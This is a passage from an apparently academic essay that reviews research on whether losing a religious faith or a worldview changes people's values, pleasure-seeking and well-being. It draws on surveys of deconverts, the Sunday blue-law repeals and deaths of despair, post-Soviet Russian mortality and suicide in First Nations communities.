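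The measurements don't support the contrast between demoralisation and depression well. Valton and colleagues' summary of the research suggests that depressed people also keep much of their momentary pleasure, so keeping it doesn't clearly distinguish demoralised people. The second difference is no clearer. Valton and colleagues suggest that depressed people may refuse effort because they have low confidence, which is very close to the sense of incompetence that is supposed to mark the demoralised.

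The usual questionnaires don't test the claim either. The Demoralization Scale, which the psychiatrist David Kissane and colleagues published in 2004, covers meaning, low mood, discouragement, helplessness and failure, but it has no question about enjoying things as they happen, so a patient with a high score may or may not have kept that pleasure. Kissane's team did find patients who were demoralised without meeting the criteria for depression, which supports treating demoralisation as a separate problem but doesn't tell us what those patients still enjoyed. To find out, researchers would have to ask demoralised and depressed patients about their pleasure during ordinary days, and no one has shown that the two groups would answer differently.

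### Living without much meaning

Many people who find little meaning in their lives are not distressed by it. In *Deutsche in der Sinnkrise?* (2008), Schnell surveyed 603 people chosen to be broadly representative of German adults. Earlier questionnaires had treated a meaningful life and a painful lack of meaning as opposite ends of one scale. Schnell measured them separately, so a person could score low on both.

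She found that 61 per cent had a sense of meaning and 4 per cent were in a crisis of meaning, experiencing their lives as meaningless and suffering from it. The other 35 per cent were existentially indifferent. They experienced little meaning and were not troubled by it.

Frankl had estimated that about 20 per cent of people had an illness caused by lack of meaning. His student Elisabeth Lukas seemed to confirm this in 1969, when she asked 1,000 Austrians in the street about the meaning of their lives. She found a problem in the answers of 11.9 per cent, and reached 19.8 per cent only by assuming that half of those who would not answer had one too. Schnell's 4 per cent, on the other hand, may be too low. She points out that about 5 per cent of Germans are depressed at any one time, and that depressed people may not feel like answering 151 questions.

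The indifferent are a problem for the view that pleasure takes over, because if it did, they should be the ones living for it. On a 0-to-5 scale of togetherness and well-being, which covers fun, comfort and love, they scored 3.08, compared with 3.10 for people in crisis and 3.54 for people with a sense of meaning. The indifferent scored highest on order, which includes tradition, reason and being down to earth. They differed most from people in crisis in caring less about knowing themselves, and they also cared less about religion and about leaving something behind for others.

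Existentially indifferent people are nearly as much of a problem for the view that motivation fails. Job satisfaction, also rated from 0 to 5, averaged 2.42 among people in crisis, 3.53 among the indifferent and 3.96 among people with a sense of meaning. In *Existential Indifference* (2010), Schnell reported that the indifferent were no more anxious or depressed than people with a sense of meaning, although they were less satisfied with life. So a person can get by with little meaning, though with somewhat less enjoyment.

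Schnell suggested that the indifferent may be hiding an emptiness from themselves, which would explain their lack of interest in self-knowledge, or they may be content without strong passions. She thought that in either case Frankl's will to meaning could not be a need like hunger, which hurts when it goes unmet.

The share of indifferent people may depend heavily on the country and on how researchers recruit. Bruno Damásio and Sílvia Koller (2015) surveyed about 3,000 Brazilians, classed roughly a tenth of them as indifferent and found crises of meaning to be about as rare as in Germany. Neither survey asked whether people had once had an organising value and lost it. Many of the indifferent may never have had one, in which case we could learn little from their calm about what happens to a believer who stops believing.

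### Which comes first

Depressed people often say that life is meaningless. They may have become depressed because their lives lost meaning, as the view that motivation fails requires, or they may have become depressed for other reasons and then come to see life as meaningless. Schnell notes that a crisis of meaning can either trigger depression or result from it.

Studies that follow people over time give some support to the first reading. Nathan Mascaro and David Rosen (2005) questioned American students twice, two months apart. Students who began with a stronger sense of meaning had fewer symptoms of depression at the end, even after accounting for their symptoms at the start. Schnell and Henning Krampe (2022) followed German-speaking adults during the Covid pandemic and found that a crisis of meaning predicted more distress months later. But a lack of meaning can be an early sign of depression,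 in which case it would predict the illness without causing it.

There is also direct evidence for the second reading. Laura King, Joshua Hicks and colleagues (2006) put some students in a good mood in the laboratory, and those students rated their lives as more meaningful than the others did, though nothing about their lives or beliefs had changed. If a small lift in mood does this, months of low mood could presumably make life seem less meaningful. Even Chopra's account of demoralisation fits this order better than the other, because the patients it describes lose confidence first, then hope, and only at the end meaning and purpose. Someone who loses a faith through argument loses meaning first.

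Both readings may be true, since someone who has lost their purpose may do less, enjoy less and so find even less reason to do things. Behavioural activation is a treatment that tries to interrupt this loop. The therapist and patient plan specific activities, such as seeing a friend on Tuesday. The patient does them as planned, without waiting to feel like it, and interest is supposed to follow.

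In 1996 Neil Jacobson and colleagues compared activation alone with a full course of cognitive therapy, which also works on patients' beliefs about themselves and the world. The two treatments did about equally well among 150 depressed patients. David Richards and colleagues (2016) repeated the comparison with 440 adults in England. After a year both groups averaged 8.4 on a 27-point depression scale, although the staff who delivered activation were less highly trained. Valton and colleagues mention a recent experiment in which planning activities changed how even healthy people dealt with effort.

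A treatment can work without reversing the cause of an illness, so these trials don't prove that depression produces meaninglessness. They do suggest that many people can recover their interest in things without first settling what life is for. They also suggest that the former believer in the invented example could start campaigning before the new value has grown, given a plan and another person who expects them to keep to it. But the patients had come for treatment and presumably wanted to get better, so their therapists had at least one motive to work with.

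## Do people's values change when they lose their faith?

Those trials recruited people because they were depressed, not because they had lost a faith. But psychologists have also surveyed ordinary believers for years, before and after some of them left their religion. Participants report what they value, including pleasure, so these surveys come closer than anything so far to testing the four answers on people who lost an organising value.

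### Ten values

Most of these studies use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's 1992 theory, which distinguishes ten values. *Causal relationship between religiosity and value priorities*, by Chan, Lau and colleagues, defines them roughly as follows.

| Value | What a person who holds it cares about |
|---|---|
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge |
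| Hedonism | Their own pleasure |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources |
| Security | A safe and stable society, relationships and self |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking social rules |
| Tradition | The customs of their culture or religion |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people close to them |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature |

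The order matters because Schwartz arranged the values in a circle, with universalism leading back to self-direction. People who care a lot about one value tend to care about its neighbours and to care less about the values on the opposite side. Tradition, for example, is opposite stimulation. In Schwartz's survey, people rate 57 items from −1 (against their principles) to 7 (supremely important).

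If pleasure becomes people's main motive after they lose their faith, they should value hedonism more, and if survival does, they should value security more. If they keep their old values, they should value benevolence about as much as before.

Some people rate nearly every value as important, so Schwartz advised researchers to subtract each person's average rating from all their ratings. This has side effects, which we can see by treating the weights in the invented example as ratings.

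| | Faith | Family | Comfort | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings before | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2.67 |
| Ratings after only faith goes | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Adjusted scores before | 2.33 | −0.67 | −1.67 | 0 |
| Adjusted scores after | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Comfort seems to rise by 1.67 points, although the person cares about it as much as before. The distortion is much smaller with ten values than with three, but it always pushes the other scores up when one falls. So a small rise in hedonism among people who leave a religion would be weak evidence that pleasure takes over, and no rise at all would be evidence against it. The adjustment also hides some losses of motivation, because if a person rated everything one point lower, their adjusted scores would stay the same.

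### Leavers were different before they left

Suppose believers rate tradition at 6 on average, former believers at 4 and people who never believed at 3. The former believers may have started at 6 and dropped 2 points when they lost their faith. Or they may have been at 4 all along, and left partly because they never cared much for tradition. Psychologists call the second possibility selection, and a survey taken only once can't rule it out.

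Saroglou, Karim and Day (2020) surveyed 404 adults in Belgium for *Personality and values of deconverts*. Former believers resembled lifelong non-believers in some ways, but on several values they fell between non-believers and believers. They were close to believers in valuing benevolence and in placing little value on power and hedonism, though age differences between the groups partly explained this. Nobody had measured the former believers' values while they still believed, so the study can't show whether those values changed.

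When people recall their past, they may embellish it or leave things out to make a coherent story, as Hui, Lau and colleagues point out in *Psychological Predictors of Chinese Christians' Church Attendance and Religious Steadfastness*. So the team started with people who were still Christians, surveying 932 Chinese Protestants, nearly all in Hong Kong, three times over about a year. By the end, 52 had stopped calling themselves Christians at least once.

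On average, these 52 had already cared more than the others about self-direction, stimulation and hedonism, and less about conformity, tradition and benevolence. The researchers then looked for the characteristics that best predicted leaving, excluding tradition because its definition includes following religious customs. Self-direction, stimulation and power remained as predictors, but hedonism did not. Someone who scored one point higher on self-direction had about a third of the odds of staying Christian.

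Hedonism did predict which churchgoers would stop going to church. The 805 Christians who had been to church in the previous four weeks also scored lower on hedonism than the 127 who hadn't, with adjusted scores of −0.83 and 0.10, a gap of about three quarters of a standard deviation. So believers who cared more about pleasure were already less likely to go to church while they still had their faith, or at least still called themselves Christians.

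With only 52 leavers, a different sample could easily produce a different list of predictors. But a longer study by the same psychologist, *Psychological changes during faith exit* (Hui, Cheung and colleagues, 2018), found that leavers started out much the same. It followed 632 Chinese Protestants for three years, during which 188 left the faith. According to *What are the psychological effects of losing your religion?* (Jarrett, 2018), the future leavers began with less trust in others and lower emotional stability than those who stayed. They also placed less value on conformity, tradition and benevolence, and more on self-direction, hedonism and power.

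When all of these people still called themselves Protestants, those who would later lose their faith already cared more about pleasure than those who would keep it. A researcher who had met them only at the end might have concluded that losing their faith caused the difference.

### What changed afterwards

Hui's team gave the same questionnaires six times over the three years. The leavers' values changed in much the same way as those of the Protestants who stayed, except that stimulation rose more among leavers, while hedonism and security did not. This is the most direct test of the view that pleasure and survival take over when people lose their faith, and the results go against it.

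The test isn't very sensitive, because in the earlier study a person's answers to the different hedonism questions agreed poorly with each other. Their reliability was 0.57, where 1 would be perfect, so a small rise could have gone undetected. The rise in stimulation fits Durkheim's idea that people who lose their limits crave novelty, but it could be due to chance. If the ten values are independent, comparing two groups on all of them at the usual 5 per cent threshold gives about a 40 per cent chance of at least one false positive.

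There is some evidence that religion restrains the desire for pleasure. In 2009, Chan and colleagues compared 1,242 Christians with 2,006 non-believers, most of them in Hong Kong, and the Christians scored 0.67 points lower on hedonism. Three years later, the researchers surveyed 695 of these people again. Christians now scored 0.17 points lower on hedonism than non-believers who had given the same answers about it in 2009. The researchers took this to mean that religion may change how much people value pleasure. If so, hedonism should rise when people leave their religion.

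However, noise in people's answers could produce this result on its own. Suppose a Christian and a non-believer both rated hedonism at 3 in 2009, when Christians averaged 2 and non-believers 4. The Christian's answer was probably a little high by chance, and the non-believer's a little low. Three years later they will tend to answer closer to 2 and 4, so the Christian will seem to have become less interested in pleasure even if neither has changed. Chan's team found differences over time in four values, all in the same direction as the gaps in 2009. A real influence of religion would produce the same pattern, so the cause remains unclear.

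The leavers in Hui's study also came to believe more strongly in fate control, the idea that fate governs life but people can still influence it. Perhaps some of them replaced one controlling power with another, as the theory of compensatory control predicts. But in the earlier study, Christians who didn't go to church believed more in fate than churchgoers did, so this change may also have begun before they left.

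### Better for some, worse for others

On average, people don't seem to feel much better or worse after leaving their faith. *Psychological change before and after religious conversion and deconversion* (Bleidorn, Lenhausen and colleagues, 2024) used 11 waves of a survey of about 20,000 Dutch adults. The well-being of the 450 who left Christianity did not change.

Hui's study suggests that this average may combine two groups. Compared with people who stayed, about half of the leavers had fewer symptoms such as depression and anxiety after leaving, and the other half had more. Jarrett says that leavers who were outgoing and had enough psychological resources tended to do well, while those who were already anxious and vulnerable tended to get worse. Hui's team used a statistical method that groups people by how their symptoms change over time, and it can split a continuous range of changes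 into separate groups. The even split may therefore partly reflect the method, but the variation itself is credible.

People who lose their faith describe mixed feelings. *The Experience of Deconversion Among Polish Catholic Adolescents* (2025) reviews earlier work in which people often felt profound relief at escaping constraining doctrines. It also lists grief, guilt, despair and loneliness as part of losing a faith. A person could feel all of these within a month, and a yearly questionnaire would record only the most recent.

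The results for personality are harder to reconcile. In the Dutch survey, leavers became slightly less agreeable, less conscientious and less open to new experiences around the time they left. Hui's team found that leavers' personalities changed no more than those of people who stayed. *Religion and the Development of Character* (Stronge, Bulbulia and colleagues, 2020) followed people in New Zealand for nine years. According to a summary on Patheos, leavers became less agreeable before they left. They also rose in honesty-humility, a trait that includes modesty and a lack of greed, which doesn't fit well with the idea that they were about to give in to their appetites.

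Another Dutch analysis, *Transactional effects between personality and religiosity*, followed more than 12,000 people and found that when a person became more agreeable or outgoing, their belief in God tended to rise afterwards. So becoming less agreeable may cause a person to lose some belief. The New Zealand pattern fits this order. The Dutch drop at the time of leaving could simply occur because people who have just told their parents they no longer believe might rate themselves as less easy to get along with.

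### Religious residue

Some psychologists think that people change little after leaving their religion, and they call what remains religious residue. *Religious residue* (Van Tongeren et al., 2021) tested this idea in three studies.

In the first study in *People who have lost their religion show “residues” of religious past* (Young, 2020), about 3,000 people in the United States, the Netherlands and Hong Kong answered questions about their religion, how helpful they were and whether they preferred everyone in a group to do well or to come out ahead themselves. About 21 per cent were former believers. In each country, currently religious people scored highest on helpfulness and concern for the group, followed by former believers and then people who had never been religious.

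The second study tested behaviour by letting its 1,626 participants give part of their payment to the charity Save the Children and volunteer 5 to 15 minutes for an extra survey. Believers gave more money than former believers, who gave more than people who had never been religious, so residue appeared in donations. It did not appear in the time people gave. Among those who volunteered for the extra survey, former believers gave less time than believers, and there was no sign that they gave more than the never religious.

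Young objects that the participants had just answered questions about their religion, which could have reminded believers and former believers to be generous. That is possible, but such brief reminders have had little effect in some large studies, including the attempt to repeat the experiment on thoughts of death. Selection seems a bigger problem, because if people who leave were less devout than other believers to begin with, they would fall in the middle even if leaving changed nothing.

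The third study addressed this with a panel of 31,604 New Zealanders surveyed between 2009 and 2017. Volunteers who lost their religion in any given year were much more likely to keep volunteering than to stop. This is good evidence that most volunteers don't help others only because God tells them to. It doesn't show that religion gave them the habit. Many people without a religion volunteer, as Young points out, and volunteering may be an important part of how they see themselves. It would help to know how many volunteers who kept their religion also stopped volunteering each year.

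Schwadel, Hardy and colleagues (2021), in *The values of religious nones, dones, and sacralized Americans*, tested whether religion still influenced former believers' values, using Schwartz's value categories and a survey that followed young Americans from adolescence to their mid-to-late twenties. In ChurchLeaders' *Done With Religion?*, the researchers write that young adults who had stayed religious were the most likely to support security, conformity and tradition, followed by those who had left religion and then those who had never been religious. Former believers also scored between the other two groups on benevolence, but their difference from the never religious could have been due to chance.

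These four values all concern other people and social order, so the pattern doesn't show whether leavers came to care more about pleasure. It also fits poorly with the idea that survival takes over, since leavers supported security less than those who stayed. The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *‘Residue effect’* reports that young people who became religious emphasised security even more than those who had always been religious. Schwadel's team also could not establish whether these converts learned this from their new group or joined because they already valued security. Similarly, people who left may have come to value security less after leaving, or they may have left because they already valued it less.

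Chan's team mentions a separate study of Chinese converts, in which people's values did not predict who would convert, but some of the converts' values changed afterwards. In Hong Kong, then, people's values seem to play a larger part in leaving the church than in joining it. If so, a former believer's middle position would reflect both how religion changed them and what they were like before.

*To Hell With the Devil*, a study of 925 people, found that former believers also retained some of religion's more negative beliefs, which one would expect them to want to drop. This residue is hard to explain as reinterpretation, because someone who no longer believes in God but still half fears punishment has not given that fear a new meaning. It looks more like the lasting effect of training that Nietzsche saw in the English.

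### Where residue gives out

Part of the residue may be continued religious belief. The Pew Research Center (2024) found that most Americans without a religious affiliation still believe in God or another higher power, although very few go to services regularly. Studies that classify people by whether they identify with a religion will therefore count many believers as people who have left. A woman who has left her congregation and stopped calling herself a Methodist, but still prays, may have much the same values as before because her organising value may be intact.

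People's politics seem to change more than their values do. *Religious Dones Become More Politically Liberal After Leaving Religion* (2025) combines eight samples from three countries, with 11,017 people, some of whom the researchers followed over time. Former believers were more liberal than people who were still religious. Petrova (2025) reports in *Study finds a shift toward liberal politics after leaving religion* that their views often resembled those of people who had never been religious, so religious residue may not extend to overall politics.

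Someone who loses their faith might go on volunteering but change how they vote, perhaps because they valued helping for its own sake but held many political views because of their religion, just as Miriam wanted the vaccine only because she didn't want the flu. *New research shows God-believing 'nones' align closely with religious Americans* (Gayman, 2026) reports Schwadel's finding that unaffiliated Americans who believe in God were far more likely than other unaffiliated people to share the policy preferences of religious Americans. This fits the idea that political views depend on believing in God, in which case we would expect people to keep those views when they stop identifying with a religion but change them when they stop believing. But people's politics might also make it easier or harder for them to believe, and churches teach politics as well as theology.

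Chen and Streib (2026) challenge the idea of residue more broadly in their preprint, *Characteristics, Predictors and Outcomes of Religious Deconversion*. They drew on two decades of research in Germany and the United States with 4,451 people, 502 of whom they could follow over time. They compared people who had left their childhood religion with people who had stayed, using measurements from about eight years before and eight years after the leavers left. They measured how central religion was to people, how they pictured God, whether they had had mystical experiences, and their well-being, personality and concern for the next generation. Scores were generally lower after leaving. Chen and Streib conclude that signs of residue give way to a trend towards religious irrelevance, in which religion matters less and less.

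These results do not flatly contradict Van Tongeren's, because Chen and Streib mostly asked whether religion still matters to people, while Van Tongeren asked whether former believers still behave generously. Someone can forget what they thought about God and still give to charity. The disagreement is sharper over religious beliefs themselves. The study of lingering negative beliefs found that they persist, while Chen and Streib expect them to fade. Both could be right if the former believers in the study of negative beliefs had left religion more recently, but we can't tell from a single survey.

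Even eight years is short for Nietzsche's question, which was about habits that parents pass to their children. Still, looking that far back is useful. Chen and Streib found that eight years before leaving, future leavers were already less inclined to think their religion's texts and teachings were true, and less likely to describe themselves as religious.

### The invented believer again

The evidence best fits case (a) in the opening example, in which the person loses faith and keeps everything else. The people in Hui's study who left their faith cared about family, comfort and the rest about as much as before, as far as ten values can capture this. But the example cut the weight on faith from 5 to 0 in one step, and the studies suggest that for real leavers the weight is already well below 5 before they leave.

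If the weight on faith falls gradually, serving the congregation and spending the evening with family become equally attractive at a weight of 2.5, where both are worth 8.5. Below that, the person stays home, even though they may still have nearly half their faith and call themselves a Christian. Hui's earlier study found that Christians who weren't going to church were far more likely than churchgoers to leave the faith within the year.

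Suppose that a survey begins when the weight has reached 2. The value of the best thing the person can do with an evening has already fallen from 16 to 8, and it falls to 6 when the last of the faith goes. The person therefore loses 8 of the 10 points before the study starts, and the researchers observe only the last 2. This may be why Bleidorn's team found no change in well-being and Hui's team found almost no change in values. The Dutch leavers' beliefs and religious practice declined both before and after they left.

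Case (b), in which a person who loses their faith also stops valuing their family and drinks, is a poor description of leavers in general. Benevolence is the value closest to love of one's family, and it didn't fall more among Hui's leavers than among those who stayed. Some people may still fit (b), because an average can hide a minority whose love of others depended on God.

In case (c), every weight shrinks and the person does nothing. This might describe some of the leavers whose symptoms got worse, but more anxiety or sadness isn't the same as losing interest in everything, and the surveys didn't measure what people would still make an effort for.

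If the weight on faith moves to service to others, as in case (d), benevolence or universalism should rise more among leavers than among stayers, but neither did. The New Zealand volunteers don't support (d) over (a) either, because people who had always wanted to help for its own sake would also have kept volunteering. To detect this shift, researchers would have to ask people before they left why they helped, and none of these studies seems to have done so.

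The rise in stimulation may be an early sign that people are looking for new meaning, and the move to liberal politics may give some of them a cause. Three years may be too short for a new purpose to become detectable. There is little evidence either way.

### People the surveys miss

All of these people chose to leave their religion, over years and often because it had stopped suiting them, whereas Plenty Coups did not choose to lose the buffalo. Someone who cared about little besides God and suddenly became convinced that there is no God would be closer to Mill's crisis, but large surveys include too few such people to study separately.

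The surveys also lose many participants, and the former believers who are struggling most may be the least likely to keep responding. In Hui's first study, only 932 of 2,331 eligible Christians completed all three questionnaires. Those who dropped out before the last one were less emotionally stable than those who stayed, valued tradition and benevolence less, and valued power more. The future leavers in the longer study had roughly the same profile at the start. In Germany, researchers at Bielefeld University interviewed people who had left religious organisations and tried to reach them again ten years later, but re-interviewed only about 53.

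Nearly all the people in these studies who left their faith had been Christians in rich places where leaving is legal and fairly common. Most of the samples are Western, and many people in the Hong Kong studies were students who had first encountered Christianity at secondary school. When they leave, they may return to the way their parents always lived. The same may not be true of someone whose whole family and village share the faith. Even in Hong Kong, people who leave usually give up a congregation as well as a belief, and researchers have linked going to church to how long people live and how they feel.

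## Lost belief or lost community

People who stop believing often also stop seeing the people they believed with. If they then start drinking, either loss could be the cause. Suppose a strict community expels the believer in the invented example and forbids the family any contact with them. The believer can no longer serve the congregation or spend an evening at home. Drinking is the only option left that has any value to them, so they drink, although faith, family and comfort matter to them exactly as much as before. An observer could easily conclude, wrongly, that they now cared more about pleasure than about faith or family.

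To find out whether losing a worldview causes heavy drinking or despair, researchers need to study people who lost their beliefs but kept their community, or the other way round.

### What happened when the shops opened on Sundays

Many American states once had "blue laws" that banned most work and trade on Sundays. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that such a law could be unconstitutional if its bans were unrelated to the state's goal. Courts then struck down many of these laws because their lists of forbidden activities were hard to justify. One law allowed shops to sell radios but not television sets. Once a state's law was gone, people who went to church could have to give up a morning of shopping or paid work.

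In *Deaths of Despair and the Decline of American Religion* (2023), the economists Giles, Hungerman and Oostrom used these repeals to study what happens when people go to church less for a reason unrelated to their faith. They compared 13 states that repealed broad, statewide laws between 1969 and 1991 with 11 states that had no such law in those years.

The method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose that the death rate rises from 40 to 47 per 100,000 people in a repealing state and from 45 to 50 in the other states. The repealing state's rate would probably have risen by 5 anyway, so researchers attribute the other 2 to the repeal. Giles and colleagues also allowed each state to follow its own long-term trend.

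They first checked whether the repeals had reduced church attendance, using a national survey that asked about 20,000 people in these states how often they went. Among people aged 45 to 64, the share going every week fell by about 9 percentage points, though in a group this small that could be due to chance (p = 0.11). Among adults of all ages, the share fell by about 8 points, a drop unlikely to be due to chance.

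They then used death certificates to count suicides, drug poisonings and deaths from liver disease, which the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton had named "deaths of despair". Among people aged 45 to 64, the repeals raised these deaths by about 2.2 per 100,000 a year, or 4 per cent of the average rate of 51. There was no clear rise among younger or older adults.

The *Journal of the European Economic Association* later published the study, and Giles, Hungerman and Oostrom's *Appendix for "Deaths of Despair and the Decline of American Religion"* gives the same estimates. The estimate stays between 1.8 and 2.7 whichever state they leave out. Without the trends it is 5.3, and a newer method that better handles repeals in different years gives about 7. So the direction of the result is fairly secure, and the headline figure is the most cautious of several.

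Suicide accounts for 1.2 of the 2.2 extra deaths and is the only one of the three causes with a clear rise. Deaths from liver disease rose by 0.7 and from drug poisonings by 0.2, and either increase could be due to chance.

### Participation or belief

Giles and colleagues think these people died because they had stopped taking part in a religious community, not because they had stopped believing. Their evidence is that the share of Americans who prayed every day stayed flat through the 1980s and 1990s, while attendance fell. But this is a national trend, and they did not test whether people prayed or believed less after a repeal. The survey also asked how strong people's religious affiliation was. After a repeal, the share of those aged 45 to 64 who called it weak, or said they had no religion, rose by 19 points, twice the drop in attendance. Some of them may have meant that they rarely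 saw their congregation any more, and others that they were no longer sure about God.

In *Did the Decline in Religiosity Cause Deaths of Despair?*, published by the Institute for Family Studies, Charles Fain Lehman argues that both questions measure social connection at least as much as belief. If so, he says, where people find company, whether at church, at work or in a bowling league, may matter less than whether they find it at all.

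The little evidence on substitutes is discouraging. According to the Belarusian newspaper Nasha Niva, Giles and colleagues found that people did not see friends more often or join clubs after the repeals. In an American survey by Chaeyoon Lim and Robert Putnam (2010), 33 per cent of weekly churchgoers with three to five close friends in the congregation said they were extremely satisfied with their lives, compared with 19 per cent of weekly churchgoers with no friends there and 19 per cent of people who never went. But the friendships made a difference only for people who considered their religion an important part of who they were, so belief and company may each depend on the other.

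Sunday alcohol sales are a rival explanation for the rise in deaths. The Economist's *Power of the pew* says they may account for some of it, but notes that suicides rose most. Giles and colleagues reply that states usually regulated Sunday alcohol under separate laws, and that an earlier study of the repeals found more heavy drinking only among people who were already religious. The second reply is stronger, because cheaper or easier drinking should have tempted everybody, religious or not. That finding also counts against the idea that people suffered because they had lost a shared day off with their families. But death certificates don't record religion, so nobody can check whether the people who died had ever gone to church.

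Critics have attacked the study's larger claim more than its findings on the repeals. By 1995, deaths of despair among middle-aged white Americans were about 5 per 100,000 above their earlier trend. Giles and colleagues reason that if a 10-point drop in attendance causes 2 extra deaths per 100,000, the similar drop among middle-aged white Americans without a degree explains about 40 per cent of this rise. Lehman objects that the supply of opioids explains far more of the later rise. The newsletter Slow Boring calls "despair" a construct with little evidence behind it, on the grounds that the rise is overwhelmingly in overdoses and has not happened in Europe.

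These objections don't apply to the suicides that followed the repeals, most of which came long before the opioid epidemic. The European comparison is a bigger problem. In Belgium, for example, the share of people attending services weekly fell from 38 per cent in 1973 to 27 per cent in 1985. If losing a congregation causes deaths, there should have been extra deaths there too. The appendix compares death rates across countries only from 1979, so it misses about half of that period.

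Data on individuals are consistent with the findings from the repeals. *Religious Service Attendance and Deaths Related to Drugs, Alcohol, and Suicide* followed American nurses and other health professionals for up to 26 years. Women who attended services at least weekly had about a third of the risk of these deaths that non-attenders had, and men had about two thirds. However, people who are becoming depressed may stop going out, including to church, so part of the difference is probably due to depression reducing attendance.

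### Russia after communism

People in the Soviet Union lost an official worldview, their savings and often their jobs within a few years. Francis Notzon and colleagues (1998) found that Russian men's life expectancy fell from 63.8 years in 1990 to 57.7 in 1994, and women's from 74.4 to 71.2. The suicide rate rose by more than half. Because these losses happened together, it is hard to tell how much disillusionment contributed to the deaths.

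The timing fits alcohol better. In 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev restricted the production and sale of alcohol, and men's life expectancy rose by about three years by 1987, though nobody attributes the rise to renewed faith in communism. Jay Bhattacharya, Christina Gathmann and Grant Miller (2013) compared Russian regions and found that where people had drunk most before the campaign, deaths fell most during it and rose most after it. They concluded that the end of the campaign explains a large share of the crisis. Some of the men who died in the early 1990s would have died earlier without the campaign.

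Daniel Treisman (2010) emphasised the price of vodka. After the government freed most prices in 1992, vodka prices rose far less than those of other goods, so men could buy more of it even with shrunken wages. This doesn't explain why they wanted to drink so much, but Russian men had also drunk heavily in 1984, when the official worldview was still in place, so they may not have needed a new reason. Life expectancy also recovered by more than three years between 1994 and 1998, although the old belief had not returned.

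Other researchers blame the economic shock. David Stuckler, Lawrence King and Martin McKee (2009) reported that in countries that rapidly privatised state firms, deaths among working-age men rose by 12.8 per cent. They also found no clear link between privatisation and deaths where more than 45 per cent of people belonged to at least one organisation, such as a church or trade union. But John Earle and Scott Gehlbach (2010) found that the overall link disappeared under small changes to the method, such as allowing policies a short time to take effect. The finding about organisations depends on that link, so it is also in doubt as evidence that companions matter.

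Comparing countries is simpler and more telling. Czechs and Poles lost the same official worldview as Russians at almost the same time, and by 1994 their men were living longer than in 1989. A defender of the worldview explanation could answer that few Czechs or Poles had believed the official worldview, whereas Russians also lost an empire and a victory they were proud of. That may well be right, but the explanation is then hard to test without knowing who believed what in 1985.

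The older Muscovites whom anthropologist Michelle Parsons interviewed for *Dying Unneeded* (2014) talked more about being needed than about doctrine. People had mattered to their workplaces and to friends who relied on them for scarce goods, and then suddenly they didn't. They seem to have lost a role, which is different from a belief and not quite the same as company. However, most of the interviewees were survivors explaining other people's deaths.

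### Did Russians turn to survival?

The best evidence that survival became people's main concern comes from the World Values Survey, in which people in many countries answer the same questions every few years. Ronald Inglehart and Wayne Baker (2000) placed countries on a scale from "survival" to "self-expression" values. Russia and several other former communist countries moved towards survival during the 1990s, while most rich countries moved towards self-expression.

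People score higher on the survival scale if they put economic and physical security first, but also if they say that they are not very happy, that one must be careful about trusting people, that homosexuality is never justifiable, or that they would never sign a petition. A Russian who was unhappy because he had lost his savings to inflation and a friend to drink would score higher just by answering honestly. Inglehart and Baker attributed the shift towards survival values to the economic collapse. People who are suddenly poor want security more, whether or not they have lost a worldview, and the survey can't separate the effect of poverty from the effect of losing a worldview.

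Shalom Schwartz and Anat Bardi (1997) cast doubt on how much of the communist worldview Eastern Europeans had held in the first place. They compared schoolteachers in nine Eastern European countries with teachers in twelve Western ones, using surveys from around the time the communist regimes fell. The Eastern teachers cared less about equality, even though their schools and newspapers had promoted it. They also cared less about thinking for themselves, and more about hierarchy and keeping things as they were. Schwartz and Bardi argued that people had adapted to life under communism, where initiative was risky and the authorities decided most things, without absorbing its ideals.

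This is a reason not to assume that people organise their lives around the official ideology. Many may have organised their lives around family, work or private faith all along. Values learned from daily life under a regime can also outlast it. Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln (2007) found that more than ten years after reunification, East Germans still expected more from the state than West Germans did. They estimated that the difference would take one or two generations to disappear.

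Religion returned quickly, at least in name. According to a 2017 Pew Research Center report, the share of Russians calling themselves Orthodox rose from 37 per cent in 1991 to 71 per cent in 2015, but only about 6 per cent of the Orthodox went to church every week. Some may have been building new meaning, while others were probably returning to what their grandparents had believed before the state closed the churches, or expressing a Russian identity. Most regained a belief or a label but not a congregation. If Giles and colleagues are right, such a revival should have protected few people, and the death rate peaked while it was under way.

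### Suicide in First Nations communities

Michael Chandler and Christopher Lalonde (1998) studied suicide among young people in nearly 200 First Nations communities in British Columbia. Canadian governments had attacked these communities' beliefs, social ties and livelihoods together by taking their land, banning their ceremonies and sending their children to residential schools. Yet more than half of the communities had no youth suicides between 1987 and 1992, while some had rates many times the national rate.

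Chandler and Lalonde looked for six signs that a community was rebuilding or defending its culture. They asked whether it governed itself, had pursued claims to its land, and ran its own schools, health services, police and fire services, and cultural buildings. In communities with none of these, the youth suicide rate was 137.5 per 100,000 a year. The rate generally fell as the number of signs rose, and communities with all six had no youth suicides.

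The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because a community with 100 young people and a suicide rate of 137.5 per 100,000 a year would average only 0.8 suicides in six years, and would have none about 44 per cent of the time by chance. The gradual fall across many communities is better evidence, but it doesn't prove that the services prevented suicides, because a community that wins control of its schools may already have had steadier families, more money or better leaders.

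Chandler and Lalonde's explanation was about belief. They thought young people need some way to see themselves as the same person over time, which their culture normally gives them, and that without it they have little reason to care about their own future. In earlier interviews, most suicidal teenagers in hospital could not explain what made them the same person as before. But the six signs are institutions. A community-run fire service doesn't obviously teach teenagers anything about the self, though it does give some adults jobs and a say in their own affairs. The protection may come from control, as it did for the male rats that could stop the shocks.

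A later study by Darcy Hallett, Chandler and Lalonde (2007) measures something closer to culture in the ordinary sense. In communities where at least half the members could hold a conversation in the community's own language, the youth suicide rate was 13 per 100,000, against 97 elsewhere. But a language carries a worldview and also lets people talk to their older relatives, so even this result fits both lost belief and lost community as explanations.

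### Leaving a closed group

Ordinary deconversion did not change average well-being in the Dutch surveys, but most of the people who deconverted kept their families, jobs and friends. Jehovah's Witnesses who leave may find that their parents won't eat with them. A man who leaves an ultra-Orthodox Jewish community may have little secular schooling and no experience of paid work outside it.

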